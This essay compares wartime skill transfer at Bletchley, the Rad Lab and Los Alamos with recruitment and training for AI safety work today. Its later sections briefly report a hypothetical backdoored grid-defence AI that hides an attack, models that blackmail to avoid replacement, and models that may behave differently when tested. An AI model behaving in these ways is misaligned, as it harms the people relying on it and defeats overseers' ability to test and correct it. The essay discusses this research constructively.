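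Burke thinks accepting the offer might have given the Navy its own bombes up to a year earlier. That estimate may be too high. Britain was too short of bombes to send one at once, and a machine designed in 1941 would have needed changes when the Atlantic submarines adopted a fourth wheel in February 1942. The Navy also received Turing's report on Enigma in late 1941, so it had a good technical document before its new bombe team started work.

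The refusal also damaged trust, because the Navy's leaders never heard about it. They believed the British had broken a promise, and the officers who built the American bombes were still complaining in April 1944.

Tiltman had more success when he spent a month in the United States in the spring of 1942. He brought eight heavy mailbags of documents, including codebooks with the British codebreakers' notes and accounts of how they had solved several complex ciphers. The Americans did not know these methods and quickly put them to use. They had both the documents and an expert to question about them, so it is hard to say which helped more.

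### Turing's trip and the Americans in Hut 6

Alan Turing reached the United States in November 1942 and stayed for about four months. Two American naval officers had studied the bombe at Bletchley that summer, so the Americans already knew how it worked. Engineers at National Cash Register in Dayton, Ohio, were designing a faster one for the four-wheel Enigma. Turing inspected their work in December and criticized parts of the plan. The first two machines were running by the middle of 1943, and his advice may have improved them.

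He then spent about two months at Bell Laboratories in New York, where engineers were developing a machine to encipher telephone conversations. The US Army at first refused to let him see it. After returning home he began to design a much smaller machine for enciphering speech, so he probably learned at least as much on the trip as he taught.

The Americans who joined Hut 6 learned codebreaking on the job. British officials had at first wanted to keep all the work on Enigma at Bletchley, while the US Army wanted its own center in Washington. Instead, the Army sent people to work under British direction. The first six arrived on 30 August 1943 and took an intensive two-week course from John Herivel, after which they were considered ready to start as apprentices. One of them, Arthur Levenson, taught the second group. The third and largest group came in January 1944, so he must have become an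 instructor within about four months.

In a farewell letter in May 1945, Stuart Milner-Barry wrote that he had been dismayed to hear, shortly after taking over Hut 6, that the Americans were coming, because he didn't know where he would find time to train them. He now called their arrival one of the luckiest things that had happened to the hut. William Bundy, from the second group, became the head of a shift in the Watch and directed British and American codebreakers, which is a good sign that he worked independently. Milner-Barry had every reason to be kind in a farewell letter, but the promotions support his praise.

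The hut never had an all-American section, so nobody found out whether the Americans could have run one alone. The American bombe crews at Eastcote did run their own unit, the 6812th Signal Security Detachment. It required each man to understand its written instructions thoroughly before starting, and it found 425 Enigma keys by the end of the war. Written instructions were probably more useful to the bombe crews than to people in the hut, because most of the crews' decisions were routine.

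### The Rad Lab's British branch

Taffy Bowen brought British radar experience to the Rad Lab in 1940. In the autumn of 1943 the laboratory began sending its own people to a branch in Britain, beside the RAF's radar research establishment at Malvern. They helped American forces in Europe install, adjust and repair new sets, and reported problems to the designers in Massachusetts.

The Eighth Air Force needed this help with H2X, a microwave radar that showed bomber crews an outline of the ground through cloud. The first dozen aircraft with H2X had handmade sets, and they led a raid on Wilhelmshaven on 3 November 1943. The aircrews could operate the radar almost from the start, but the handmade sets probably had faults that only their builders knew how to fix. The branch stayed until the end of the war in Europe and kept introducing new equipment, so the forces never had to manage without its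 help.

### The report in Lyman Briggs's safe

In the summer of 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war. It had been sending its papers to Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, and was puzzled to get almost no response. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist at Birmingham, flew to the United States in late August, officially to discuss radar. He visited Briggs and learned that Briggs had locked the papers in his safe without showing them to his committee.

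Oliphant bluntly told the committee's members to concentrate on a bomb. In September he went to Berkeley to see Ernest Lawrence, who raised the matter with James Conant and Arthur Compton, two of the government's senior scientific advisers. On 9 October Vannevar Bush described the British findings to President Roosevelt and got permission to find out what a bomb would require.

Oliphant brought almost no skill that the Americans lacked. The reports already contained the argument, and Lawrence's laboratory had plenty of physicists who could follow it. The news also reached the Americans by other routes. Bush had heard the committee's conclusions in July, and Conant received the final report through official channels on 3 October. Oliphant probably saved some weeks and made the project seem more urgent to people who could act on it.

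### The British team at Los Alamos

By the end of 1942 the American project was far ahead, and its leaders saw less to gain from sharing. Some suspected that Britain wanted the information for its nuclear industry after the war. In January 1943 Conant set out a rule that the British would get only information they could use in the current war, which excluded most work on the bomb's design. Exchange nearly stopped until Churchill and Roosevelt signed an agreement in Quebec that August.

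Otto Frisch and Ernest Titterton reached Los Alamos in December, and the British team grew to about two dozen scientists under James Chadwick. Its members joined existing groups instead of forming their own. Frisch ran experiments on how much uranium would sustain a chain reaction, and Rudolf Peierls took over the implosion theory group. James Tuck, who had worked on armor-piercing charges in Britain, suggested using shaped explosives to focus the blast inward. His experience was valuable because few people at the laboratory understood explosives.

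These scientists were experts when they arrived, so their quick contributions are weak evidence about training beginners. Most stayed until after the bombs were dropped, so it is impossible to know how soon the laboratory could have managed without them. They also took knowledge home. After Congress cut off nearly all exchange of atomic information in 1946, William Penney, who had studied blast damage at Los Alamos, led the design of the bomb that Britain tested in October 1952. Other members of the team helped too, though building reactors and factories took up much of those six years.

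### Training American and Canadian analysts

RAF Bomber Command's operational research section was only about 13 months old when it began training analysts for the US Eighth Air Force in October 1942. It could give them reports and show them how to get raid records from busy officers. John Harlan, a lawyer who later became a Supreme Court justice, headed the American section.

The Eighth Air Force's analysts could not simply copy the British work, because Bomber Command attacked mainly at night, while the Eighth flew by day in formation and aimed with visual bombsights. They had to work out the causes of the Eighth's bombing errors themselves. Nobody seems to have recorded how long these analysts trained or when they first worked alone.

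RAF sections also trained Canadian scientists, and the Royal Canadian Air Force set up its own sections. The British also moved experienced leaders to new sections. The Air Ministry records that J. C. Bower, the first head of the Middle East section, later started one for the Australian air force's operational command.

### Skill, attention and authority

| Exchange | What people carried | Were there documents? | Length of stay | When the hosts or trainees could work alone |
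|---|---|---|---|---|
| American visit to Bletchley, 1941 | A Purple machine; an outline of the attack on Enigma | Yes, on Japanese and Italian codes; few details on Enigma | About 4 weeks* | Not from this visit, for Enigma |
| Turing's trip, 1942–43 | Advice on bombes; knowledge of speech encipherment | Yes, including his own report | About 4 months | US Navy bombes running by mid-1943 |
| Americans in Hut 6 | Codebreaking practice | Yes, with a two-week course | Up to 20 months | Some led mixed teams by 1945 |
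| Rad Lab's British branch | Installation and repair of new radar | Probably incomplete for early sets | About 20 months | The branch stayed throughout |
| Oliphant's visit, 1941 | A case for urgency | Yes, in Briggs's safe | Some weeks | Already had the main skills |
| British team at Los Alamos | Nuclear theory, explosives, blast | Yes, but exchange had nearly stopped | Up to 2 years or more | Unknown |
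| Eighth Air Force analysts | Ways to study bombing | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

\* Accounts range from two weeks to ten.

In the exchanges that clearly transferred skill, visitors stayed for months and worked on the same problems as their hosts. Collins told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that science is "more about learning a language or culture" than about following formulas, which fairly describes the apprenticeships in Hut 6. But the people who stayed longest also had the most ability and the best access to secrets, so the length of their visits doesn't fully explain the transfer of skill.

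The American visit of 1941 mainly built trust. It made later exchanges easier, and more than 200 Americans eventually worked at Bletchley. But the four visitors were junior officers who could tell only a few people what they had learned, so they could not start an Enigma program.

A short visit could matter a great deal if the visitor reached someone with the authority to act. Denniston and Oliphant both went to Washington in August 1941 with information their hosts needed. Denniston's offer went no further than Driscoll, but Oliphant went on to Lawrence after finding that Briggs had done nothing.

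## Which earlier training transferred best

James Tuck was useful at Los Alamos because he had already worked on explosive charges. Most wartime recruits lacked such direct experience and relied on skills from another subject. The skills that carried over best seem to have been quite specific, such as building circuits for short electrical pulses or piecing together a damaged text. It is harder to say whether a whole discipline prepared people well, because recruiters usually took its best students.

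### Matching skills to jobs

| Task | Backgrounds that did well | Shared skill | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building microwave radar | Nuclear physicists, especially accelerator builders | High-power radio equipment and pulse circuits | Fair: a working set in eight weeks, but the physicists disagreed about how much carried over |
| Breaking machine ciphers | Mathematicians | Reasoning about rearrangements and probability | Good: Polish and British mathematicians solved problems that had stopped Dillwyn Knox |
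| Rebuilding codebooks and translating | Classicists and other linguists | Working from fragments and unfamiliar words | Fair: good results from Bedford, but its students were unusually able |
| Analyzing military operations | Engineers, physicists and biologists | Drawing conclusions from incomplete records | Fair: an official judgment and some individual successes |
| Studying crew fatigue and night vision | Physiologists | Measuring what people can do | Weak: a close match of skills, but few results |
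| Interpreting air photographs | Archaeologists | Recognizing traces of human activity | Weak: mainly a list of people who did it |

Bletchley's work on Tunny, the German high command's teleprinter cipher, had two stages that needed different training. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, explains that Max Newman's section removed one layer of encipherment mainly by statistics, and Major Ralph Tester's section then removed the other mainly by knowledge of language. Jack Good went to Newman's section because he was a mathematician. Assigning people this way was sensible, but it gave few linguists a chance to show whether they could do the mathematicians' work.

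There were exceptions. Bill Tutte worked out how Tunny enciphered messages before anyone at Bletchley had seen the machine. He had graduated in chemistry and switched to mathematics only in 1940, according to Shiu, though he was already very good at mathematical problems. Simpson (2010) recalls in *Bayes at Bletchley Park* that Brian Augarde, joint head of the team next door to his, was a professional jazz clarinettist.

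The British Academy says Bletchley favored classicists because many of the brightest students read classics and because classicists were used to fragmentary information and unfamiliar terms. The first reason is about ability and the second about training, and either could explain the classicists' success. The Academy also lists scholars who did this work, but only those who were or became academics, so a classicist who did badly at Bletchley and left the subject would not appear.

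Its list of archaeologists who studied air photographs at RAF Medmenham, including Dorothy Garrod and Stuart Piggott, has the same problem. Some archaeologists were already using air photographs to find buried sites before the war, so archaeology was probably closer to the wartime work than it sounds.

### The mixture in operational research

Operational research is the best place to compare disciplines, because people from many of them did similar work in the same small sections. According to HistoryNet, Patrick Blackett wanted clever people who understood mathematics and would question military habits, and he cared less about their specialty. One of his recruits at Coastal Command counted 17 scientists there: eight biologists or physiologists, four mathematicians, three physicists and two astronomers. Lancaster University's list includes three communications experts and no astronomers.

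Blackett could not choose his recruits freely because most physicists were already working on radar. He had foreseen this when he recruited biologists and physiologists for his earlier group at Anti-Aircraft Command. Philip Morse built up the US Navy's group by recruiting half a dozen colleagues away from other projects in two months, according to HistoryNet. The number of biologists at Coastal Command therefore mainly reflects who was available in 1941, and is weak evidence that biology was the best preparation.

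The Air Ministry's official history concludes that engineers and physicists were the most successful, and that some scientists never grasped the principles of the work. It does not give the number of people from each field or explain how it judged success. Many of the early problems were about radar, which gave engineers and physicists an advantage. Several founders of the first sections came from radar research, so they had the most experience and the senior posts. Engineers and physicists would probably have looked more successful even if biologists had learned just as quickly.

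The biologists may have had their own advantage. A physicist can often change one condition at a time, but a biologist studying wild animals has to compare groups that differ in several ways at once. Records of battles are more like the biologist's data. For example, Coastal Command's section found that nearly 30 percent of the submarines still visible when aircraft attacked them had been in visibility of under two miles. This was much more than would be expected from how often such weather occurred, so the section concluded that submarine crews detected aircraft mainly by eye.

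Two biologists did especially well in RAF Coastal Command's Operational Research Section, in jobs that required little biology. Cecil Gordon led the study of aircraft maintenance, and C. H. Waddington eventually ran the section.

Physiologists could sometimes start with problems they already understood. *Operation research and 21 army group* (2017) describes how Omond Solandt, a Canadian physiologist, set up a laboratory at the British tank school to study how a tank's design affected its crew's efficiency and fatigue. This work soon led him to ask about every aspect of tank design, and in June 1943 his team joined the Army's operational research group.

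The Americans recruited from a wider range of fields. HistoryNet mentions insurance actuaries among the analysts who worked against submarines, and actuaries already knew how to estimate risks from past records. The US forces also recruited businessmen and lawyers. The Air Ministry reports the argument that a lawyer who had worked successfully with experts could quickly master a new problem and prepare a case. John Harlan's appointment to lead the Eighth Air Force's section shows that the Americans took this idea seriously, but not that lawyers did better than scientists.

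### What made a good analyst

According to the Air Ministry, a good operational researcher needed five things: some scientific or numerical training, skill at drawing general conclusions from particular facts, a practical outlook, imagination, and the ability to get other people to cooperate. Neither academic distinction nor flying experience was essential, though several analysts took navigation courses and one trained as a radar operator.

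Some sections complained that the RAF made too little effort to recruit aircrew with degrees who had finished their tours. S. C. Davies, one of the few they got, had done aerodynamic research and then flown Wellington bombers in the Middle East before he joined Fighter Command's section. He could presumably tell which of his colleagues' suggestions would be impossible in an aircraft.

Ability did not guarantee a practical outlook. Norbert Wiener, one of the best-known American mathematicians, had a government contract to work on aiming guns at aircraft. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* says that the government did not renew the contract because his work was not practical enough. The same history describes L. B. C. Cunningham, a British ballistics instructor who developed a mathematical theory of air combat. Warren Weaver, who oversaw Wiener's contract, praised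 Cunningham's papers to American officers, who eventually asked for a less "formidably mathematical" version. Cunningham had the right training for the problem, but someone else had to make his results usable.

The ability to secure cooperation is harder to judge. A colleague quoted by HistoryNet said Gordon had an "abrasive personality", yet all of Coastal Command's units adopted his maintenance system. A former member of Bomber Command's section told Web of Stories that its head, Basil Dickins, was "useless" because he never told Air Chief Marshal Arthur Harris anything Harris didn't want to hear. Yet few people had a more relevant background than Dickins, who had worked on using radar to guide fighters since 1936.

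The Air Ministry's history instead praises Dickins as a practical man who could work with RAF officers and advise them. The two accounts may describe the same behavior. A scientist who gets on well with his commander can advise him more easily, but may also hesitate to tell him he is wrong.

The list is still useful, but it was drawn up after it was clear who had succeeded. A recruiter could check a candidate's degree but would have found it much harder to judge his imagination in an interview.

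### Statistics without statisticians

Few trained statisticians worked at Bletchley, although several of its main problems were statistical. I. J. Good had studied pure mathematics and done no graduate work in statistics when he joined Hut 8 in May 1941. *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996) describes him as the main statistician in the teams he worked for.

Turing taught Good practical Bayesian methods, which update the odds on a hypothesis as evidence arrives, as in Banburismus. These methods were badly out of favor because the leading statisticians R. A. Fisher and Jerzy Neyman had attacked them.

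Turing also found a better way to estimate the chance of rare events. German naval operators chose three-letter groups from a book that contained up to 17,576 of them, and they chose some much more often than others. Hut 8 wanted to know how common each group was, but it had seen most of them rarely or never. The obvious estimate for a group seen *r* times in a sample of *N* is *r*/*N*, which gives every unseen group a probability of zero. Turing's estimate was:

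(*r* + 1)/*N* × (number of different groups seen *r* + 1 times)/(number of different groups seen *r* times)

Suppose the sample has 1,000 groups, with 200 different groups appearing once and 60 appearing twice. The obvious estimate of the probability of a group seen once is 1 in 1,000, or 0.001. Turing's estimate is 2/1,000 × 60/200, or 0.0006. It is lower because some of those 200 groups are rare and turned up by luck. The formula gives all the groups that have not appeared a combined probability of 200/1,000, or 20 percent.

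Edward Simpson's team used Bayesian methods on the main Japanese naval code. They tested each possible additive by subtracting it from a column of messages and looking for code groups they already knew. A particular known group would appear by chance about 3 times in 100,000 if the additive was wrong, but as often as the Japanese normally used it if the additive was right. A group that made up one in 500 code groups was therefore about 67 times as likely to appear with a correct additive as with a wrong one.

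Two less common groups could be stronger evidence together. If each made up one in 3,000, each multiplied the odds by about 11, and the pair by about 123. The team's three mathematicians turned these factors into a book of two-digit scores, so that civilians and Wrens with no mathematical training could add them up in their heads and compare the total with a threshold. Simpson wrote that they wanted to get new recruits started "with the least delay". Only the people who designed the method needed mathematics, so for most of the team it hardly mattered whose earlier training transferred best.

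Having so few statisticians probably made these people readier to use an unfashionable method. But codebreaking also avoided one of the main objections to Bayesian statistics, that the starting odds are often arbitrary. When Hut 8 knew that one of 50 alignments had to be right, it had a sensible basis for the starting odds. A trained statistician might well have accepted the method for this purpose. Good also knew the arguments, since he had read John Maynard Keynes, Frank Ramsey and Harold Jeffreys on probability.

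People with specialist training also arrived at another of Turing's ideas, which was to check the evidence as it came in and stop once it was strong enough. In the United States, the Navy wanted to know when inspectors testing a batch of ammunition could safely stop early. Two young economists at Columbia University, Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman, passed the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked out the theory. George Barnard developed the idea separately in Britain. Inventing the method therefore did not depend on a lack of specialist training, though that lack probably helped a little with the Bayesian part.

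### Near and far transfer

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which a skill helps with a similar task, from far transfer, in which it helps with a very different one. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported that people who practised estimating the areas of rectangles improved less when they judged other shapes and sizes. They argued that practice carries over to the extent that two tasks share elements. In 2017 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed research on whether training in chess, music or memory improves other abilities. The benefits almost disappeared in studies that compared the training with another activity.

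Most of the clear wartime successes look like near transfer once one breaks the job into parts. A cyclotron is very different from a radar set, but both need powerful high-frequency equipment. A classicist at Bedford was learning a new language but already knew how to memorize vocabulary and work out difficult sentences.

This research also makes it less likely that chess taught people to break ciphers. The game probably attracted people who would have been good at codebreaking anyway, and helped them find each other. In 1939 Good was the Cambridgeshire chess champion, and he knew one of his three Bletchley interviewers, Hugh Alexander, from chess.

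Training in research may transfer more widely than training in chess. In 1988 Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett reported that graduate students in psychology and medicine became much better at statistical reasoning, while students in chemistry did not. Psychology and medicine, like field biology, deal with variable subjects and uncertain causes. The finding supports the idea that biologists brought a useful way of thinking to operational research, though the study did not test biologists or anyone doing wartime work.

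### Were the recruits simply very able?

The main rival explanation is that these people would have done well whatever they had studied. Coastal Command's small section included six present or future Fellows of the Royal Society and, by Lancaster University's count, two Nobel Prize winners. Tutte, Augarde and Ann Caracristi, an English major, all succeeded at work for which their formal training had not obviously prepared them.

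Research on hiring gives this explanation some support, but suggests that ability is only part of the answer. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.31 between scores on tests of mental ability and job performance, well below an influential earlier estimate of 0.51. At 0.31, the scores account for about 10 percent of the differences in performance. Scores on tests of job knowledge had a somewhat stronger correlation with performance, at 0.40. These figures come mostly from ordinary jobs. Earlier research found that ability mattered more in complex jobs, so it may have mattered more in codebreaking.

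The wartime failures are also hard to explain by ability alone. The stockbrokers the RAF sent to its filter rooms were capable but wrong for the job. The nuclear physicists at Los Alamos were as able as any group in the war, yet they struggled with fluid dynamics. Knowledge alone was not enough either, since two retired consuls general who knew Japanese well had failed to break the attachés' cipher that John Tiltman solved.

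Already having a skill the new job required probably did most to shorten the time to a recruit's first useful task, while ability probably mattered more for independent work. Typists and machinists could start almost at once because they already knew how to do part of the job, but Tutte and Caracristi had to solve problems that no earlier course had covered.

The record is too limited to test this guess properly. Managers usually gave people work that suited their background, so mathematicians and linguists seldom attempted the same task. The closest to a fair comparison is the US Army unit history of 1944, which found that no particular background predicted success at codebreaking. That finding covered people with a wide range of education, but it was a general impression and did not compare people of equal ability. Separating the two explanations would require comparing average classicists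 and average physicists at the same job, but the wartime programs tried hard to avoid hiring people of average ability.

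## How far the wartime record applies to AI safety

Like the wartime programs, AI safety organizations try hard to hire exceptional people. They aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Alignment is the effort to prevent the last of these. Other people in the field test systems for dangerous abilities, study how they work internally, protect them from theft or advise on policy.

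Some people want AI safety to grow much faster over the next few years, and others want governments to be able to bring in experts within days of an emergency. The wartime record is a fair guide to expansion over several years but a poor guide to emergency recruitment, because most wartime recruits needed months before they could do anything difficult.

### How newcomers enter the field now

Many newcomers start with a fellowship, which is a few months of paid research under an experienced mentor. The nonprofit MATS runs one such program, which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 round and 126 (5.7 percent) received offers. The autumn round lasted ten weeks, and MATS is moving to three rounds a year. After a round, fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months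 of funding. Roughly 80 percent of those who applied in recent rounds got it, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

The AI company Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship. It reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, that over 65 percent have published work from their fellowship, and that over 35 percent of past fellows joined the company full time. Applicants do not need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning. Successful fellows have come from fields including physics, mathematics and cybersecurity.

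These figures suggest that able people can finish a supervised project within a few months. But a published paper is not necessarily a first useful task, because others may never have relied on it. Papers also tend to appear late. In MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, 22 of 30 respondents from the seventh round had published since the program, compared with 12 of 33 from the eighth, the latest round surveyed. Successful alumni were more likely to answer, so both rates are probably higher than the rates for all fellows.

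Learning to work independently takes longer. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said that three months was often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. A ten-week fellowship plus an extension lasts about 9 to 15 months. That is a reasonable guess at how long it takes to become independent, though nobody seems to have measured it. Ann Caracristi began original research on Japanese codes in less than ten months, so today's fellows may learn about as quickly as a good wartime recruit.

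MATS reports that 80 percent of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. Some would have entered the field without the program, and the figure is weak evidence of how the 94 percent of applicants who were not admitted would have done.

It is hard to know whether the programs choose the right people. MATS (2026) found that scores on an automated coding test predicted who got in. In a random pair of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher score 70 to 78 percent of the time. Among fellows, though, the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Coding ability may still matter, because mentors rated only people who had got in, and most of those could presumably code well already. But everything in the applications explained only 8 to 34 percent of the differences in ratings, depending on the round, so MATS is probably turning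 away many people who would have done well.

### The shortage of mentors

Organizations turn them away mainly for lack of supervisors. The people MATS interviewed said each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Organizations therefore prefer to hire people who need little help, and rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, much as Alastair Denniston did. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes a similar shortage of research managers, who need some knowledge of safety research as well as management experience.

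Money seems to be less scarce. A grantmaker at the foundation Coefficient Giving writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team tries to get more people working on global catastrophic risks, mainly from AI. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at the foundation, once had three weeks to learn the material for a machine-learning course before helping to teach it, according to the same essay. The field already uses recent learners as teachers, as Bedford did with Eric Ceadel, and could probably do so more often.

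Hiring can take longer than training. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organizations or recruit for them. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. One organization had 670 applicants for one post. Three organizations said they had difficulty judging credentials from outside the field. By contrast, Edward Simpson's recruitment to Bletchley took about two months, even though his interviewers could not tell him what the job was.

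Some of the interviewees had responded to an earlier article on the same subject, so people with frustrating experiences may be overrepresented. Some caution in hiring is also sensible, since a bad hire takes up the time of the same scarce supervisors. But an organization that expects a crisis within a few years loses a good part of its remaining time if it leaves a post empty for eight months.

### Experts for an emergency

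*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, examines how the US government could bring in outside experts during an AI emergency. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI produced it jointly.

It describes seven possible emergencies. In one, the companies that run regional power grids use an AI system to detect cyberattacks. The system does well in testing, but a foreign government has hidden a backdoor in it. When the attack comes, the system ignores it and reports nothing wrong. The operators cannot switch the system off without risking the grid, so they need people who can examine the model and find the backdoor.

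Most such people work outside the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which one person interviewed for the report called the government's leading group for testing AI, had slightly over 20 staff. Even the faster hiring procedures usually take three to six months. A Secret security clearance typically takes several months, and the highest clearances take at least six months and often a year or more. Noncitizens cannot get a clearance, which excludes a large share of the AI researchers in the United States. Los Alamos had fewer such restrictions, and its British team included some of its most useful specialists.

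The most ambitious recommendation is a national reserve corps. Its members would get their clearances in advance, keep their normal jobs and train together regularly, so that the government could call them up within days. Other recommendations are for agencies to list the experts they already have, arrange contracts in advance, widen their hiring powers, speed up clearances and train recruiters to judge AI skills.

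The wartime registers support parts of this plan. Britain's Central Register was slow until the Ministry of Labour appointed technical officers who could judge a scientist's work, so the advice about recruiters is sound. The registers also show that a list is of little use when everyone on it already has important work. A reserve corps would avoid some of that problem if employers agreed beforehand to release people, but an employer might still resist when the emergency came.

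The reserve would use people who already understand AI, but they would still have to learn how agencies make decisions and how to work with specialists in power grids or disease. O'Brien and colleagues recommend preparing for this before a crisis, because developing a shared technical language usually takes longer than a crisis lasts. Patrick Blackett's quick results at Coastal Command came from similar preparation, since he had already served in the navy and spent years advising the Air Ministry.

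### Recruiting professors as Vannevar Bush did

Bush got authority and money from President Roosevelt, then personally recruited a handful of senior academics, who brought in many others. AI safety funders mostly wait for people to apply. *Industrializing a small field*, an August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends that funders instead work out what research they need, find academics doing something close to it and offer them enough money to move whole research groups.

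The essay's main example is research on verification, which would let countries or companies check that others are keeping an agreement about AI. Some of this research uses a cryptographic model by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, in which people are willing to cheat only if they are unlikely to get caught. The essay reports no public sign that any AI safety funder had asked the two to do more of this work. Funders may have approached them privately, and Britain's Alignment Project already pays some cryptographers, though mostly to work on other safety problems.

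The wartime record gives the proposal good support. Ernest Lawrence's contacts filled the Rad Lab with accelerator builders within weeks, and the university groups that moved to Los Alamos brought their own equipment and working habits. A professor's group also comes with its own supervisor, so it would need less of the existing mentors' time, which may be the best reason to recruit groups as well as individuals.

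However, the physicists who went to Los Alamos had already been working on the bomb. An academic group new to AI safety would be more like the Rad Lab's physicists, who needed Taffy Bowen to tell them which problems mattered. Funders would have to pay a few experienced safety researchers to do Bowen's job, or the new groups might continue their old research under another name. Many professors had also put aside their peacetime research for the war, which gave Bush an advantage that no funder has today.

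### Clear goals and quick feedback

Several writers have compared AI projects with the Manhattan Project. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) argues that the bomb project had five advantages: the basic science already existed, the technical problem was clear, the war brought the experts together, the government spent about $30 billion in today's money, and everyone feared that Germany would get a bomb first.

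They were writing about efforts to build AI, so not all of their points apply to safety. Their argument about money is also out of date, since several companies now spend more than $30 billion a year on AI, though only a small part goes to safety. They also somewhat overstate how complete the science was. Emilio Segrè's measurements of plutonium in 1944 forced Los Alamos to abandon one bomb design and reorganize.

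Their point about a clear problem is stronger. After the first bomb test, everyone at Los Alamos knew the design worked. A codebreaker at Hut 6 knew a key was right when the message came out in German, and a Rad Lab physicist could see an echo on the screen. These signs let beginners correct their own mistakes and let supervisors check many people's work quickly. AI safety researchers often lack such a sign, because a dangerous model can behave well throughout testing.

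Even without deception, rare failures are hard to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one in 1,000 conversations. It would pass a test of 300 conversations about 74 percent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰), and a test of 3,000 about 5 percent of the time. Both figures assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in normal use, but a model that can recognize a test could pass any number of them.

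The best reply is that many safety tasks do have checkable results. Some Anthropic fellows built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of weaknesses in blockchain contracts and two previously unreported security flaws. Anyone with the right skills can confirm that these flaws exist. Others placed 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers would resort to blackmail when they faced replacement. Researchers also build "model organisms", which are models with a known flaw. A newcomer can try a detection method on one and learn at once whether it found the flaw.

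In another project, fellows got a clear answer to a question that had seemed odd, which was whether a model could pass on a preference through sequences of numbers. They had a model that preferred owls write the sequences, then trained a second model on them. The second model came to prefer owls too, but only if both had started from the same base model. The fellows could repeat the test with different models and check whether the effect appeared.

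This reply works for finding failures, but it is weaker for showing that none remain. One clear case of blackmail proves that a model can do it, while 1,000 harmless conversations are much weaker evidence that it won't. A method that catches every flaw researchers planted may also miss one that arose naturally during training. Newcomers could therefore quickly become useful at finding and measuring problems, but organizations should be much slower to rely on them to judge whether a model is safe.

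Operational research is probably closer to AI safety than codebreaking is. Like AI safety researchers, Blackett's analysts had incomplete records, few clear successes and several possible explanations for each result, but they still did useful work within months.

### What newcomers would inherit

The wartime programs with the quickest results built on a large body of earlier work. Bletchley had the Polish work on Enigma, and Los Alamos had decades of atomic physics. *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, an essay from about 2022, argues that AI safety had nothing comparable. It also argues that even 40 of the best AI scientists, with plenty of money, would be unlikely to solve the alignment problem in a few years, partly because they would not agree on what the problem was.

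As one reader of the essay commented, it was possible to calculate roughly how long a uranium bomb would take, but nobody can yet make a similar calculation for alignment. The bomb's schedule depended mainly on how much uranium-235 it needed and how quickly a factory could separate it, so dividing the amount by the rate gave the time required. Early estimates of the amount varied about tenfold, which meant anywhere from one year to ten, but experiments could narrow the range.

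The field has more to pass on now than it did in 2022. MATS alone reports 527 alumni and more than 200 publications, and researchers have released tools for testing models and tracing how they reach an answer. A newcomer can use the tools within days. But they are more like the early radar components than the Polish solution to Enigma, because they help people study the problem but don't show that it can be solved.

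Many software engineers, statisticians and security specialists already know a large part of AI safety work. An engineer who has trained large models, for example, may need to learn only how safety researchers choose and test their questions. Most of the Rad Lab's physicists had never worked with microwaves, so newcomers to AI safety could probably reach their first useful task sooner than the physicists did.

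However, some of the most useful experience is hard to get from outside. The MATS interviewees said that putting a safety method into a company's products means improving one behavior without damaging others, such as coding or factual accuracy. Outsiders cannot practice this because they lack access to the systems, so companies mostly fill these jobs from their own engineering staff. Newcomers to government also need experience of how agencies and legislatures make decisions, which they cannot get from reading alone. Compartmentalization similarly kept Edward Condon and the Los Alamos buyers from knowing enough to do their jobs properly.

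### State power, rival employers and a common enemy

Wartime governments could make people move, as the US Army did when it sent Monroe Messinger to Los Alamos. No democratic government directs AI researchers this way today.

The US government does have some power over their employers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the Defense Production Act lets the government make companies accept contracts needed for national defense. It also lets the government control the distribution of important materials, services and facilities, which might include the computing power needed to train advanced models. It is disputed whether the law would support such a broad use without approval from Congress or the courts. Even if it did, an order to a company would not stop its researchers from resigning.

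The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed requiring the leading AI companies to work together on safety research and to train their riskiest models in secure government data centers. This would have partly solved the problem of access by giving outside researchers a place to study large models.

The lack of compulsion in AI safety matters less for senior researchers than it may seem. The physicists at the Rad Lab joined voluntarily, and the leading scientists at Los Alamos could refuse to wear uniform because General Groves needed them. Compulsion mattered more for the technicians who made up much of the later workforce.

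Competition between employers may be a greater obstacle. Wartime laboratories took people from each other, but they all worked for the Allied governments. Today, according to the Institute for Law & AI report, top AI researchers can earn seven or eight figures a year, while federal salaries stop at six. Many also own shares in their companies, which creates a conflict of interest if they enter government. A company whose model had caused an emergency would also need its experts just when the government asked for them.

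Contracts like those Bush made with universities are a partial solution. A government could pay AI companies and nonprofits for research their staff do without changing employers, but it would have to be careful about paying a company to investigate its own mistakes.

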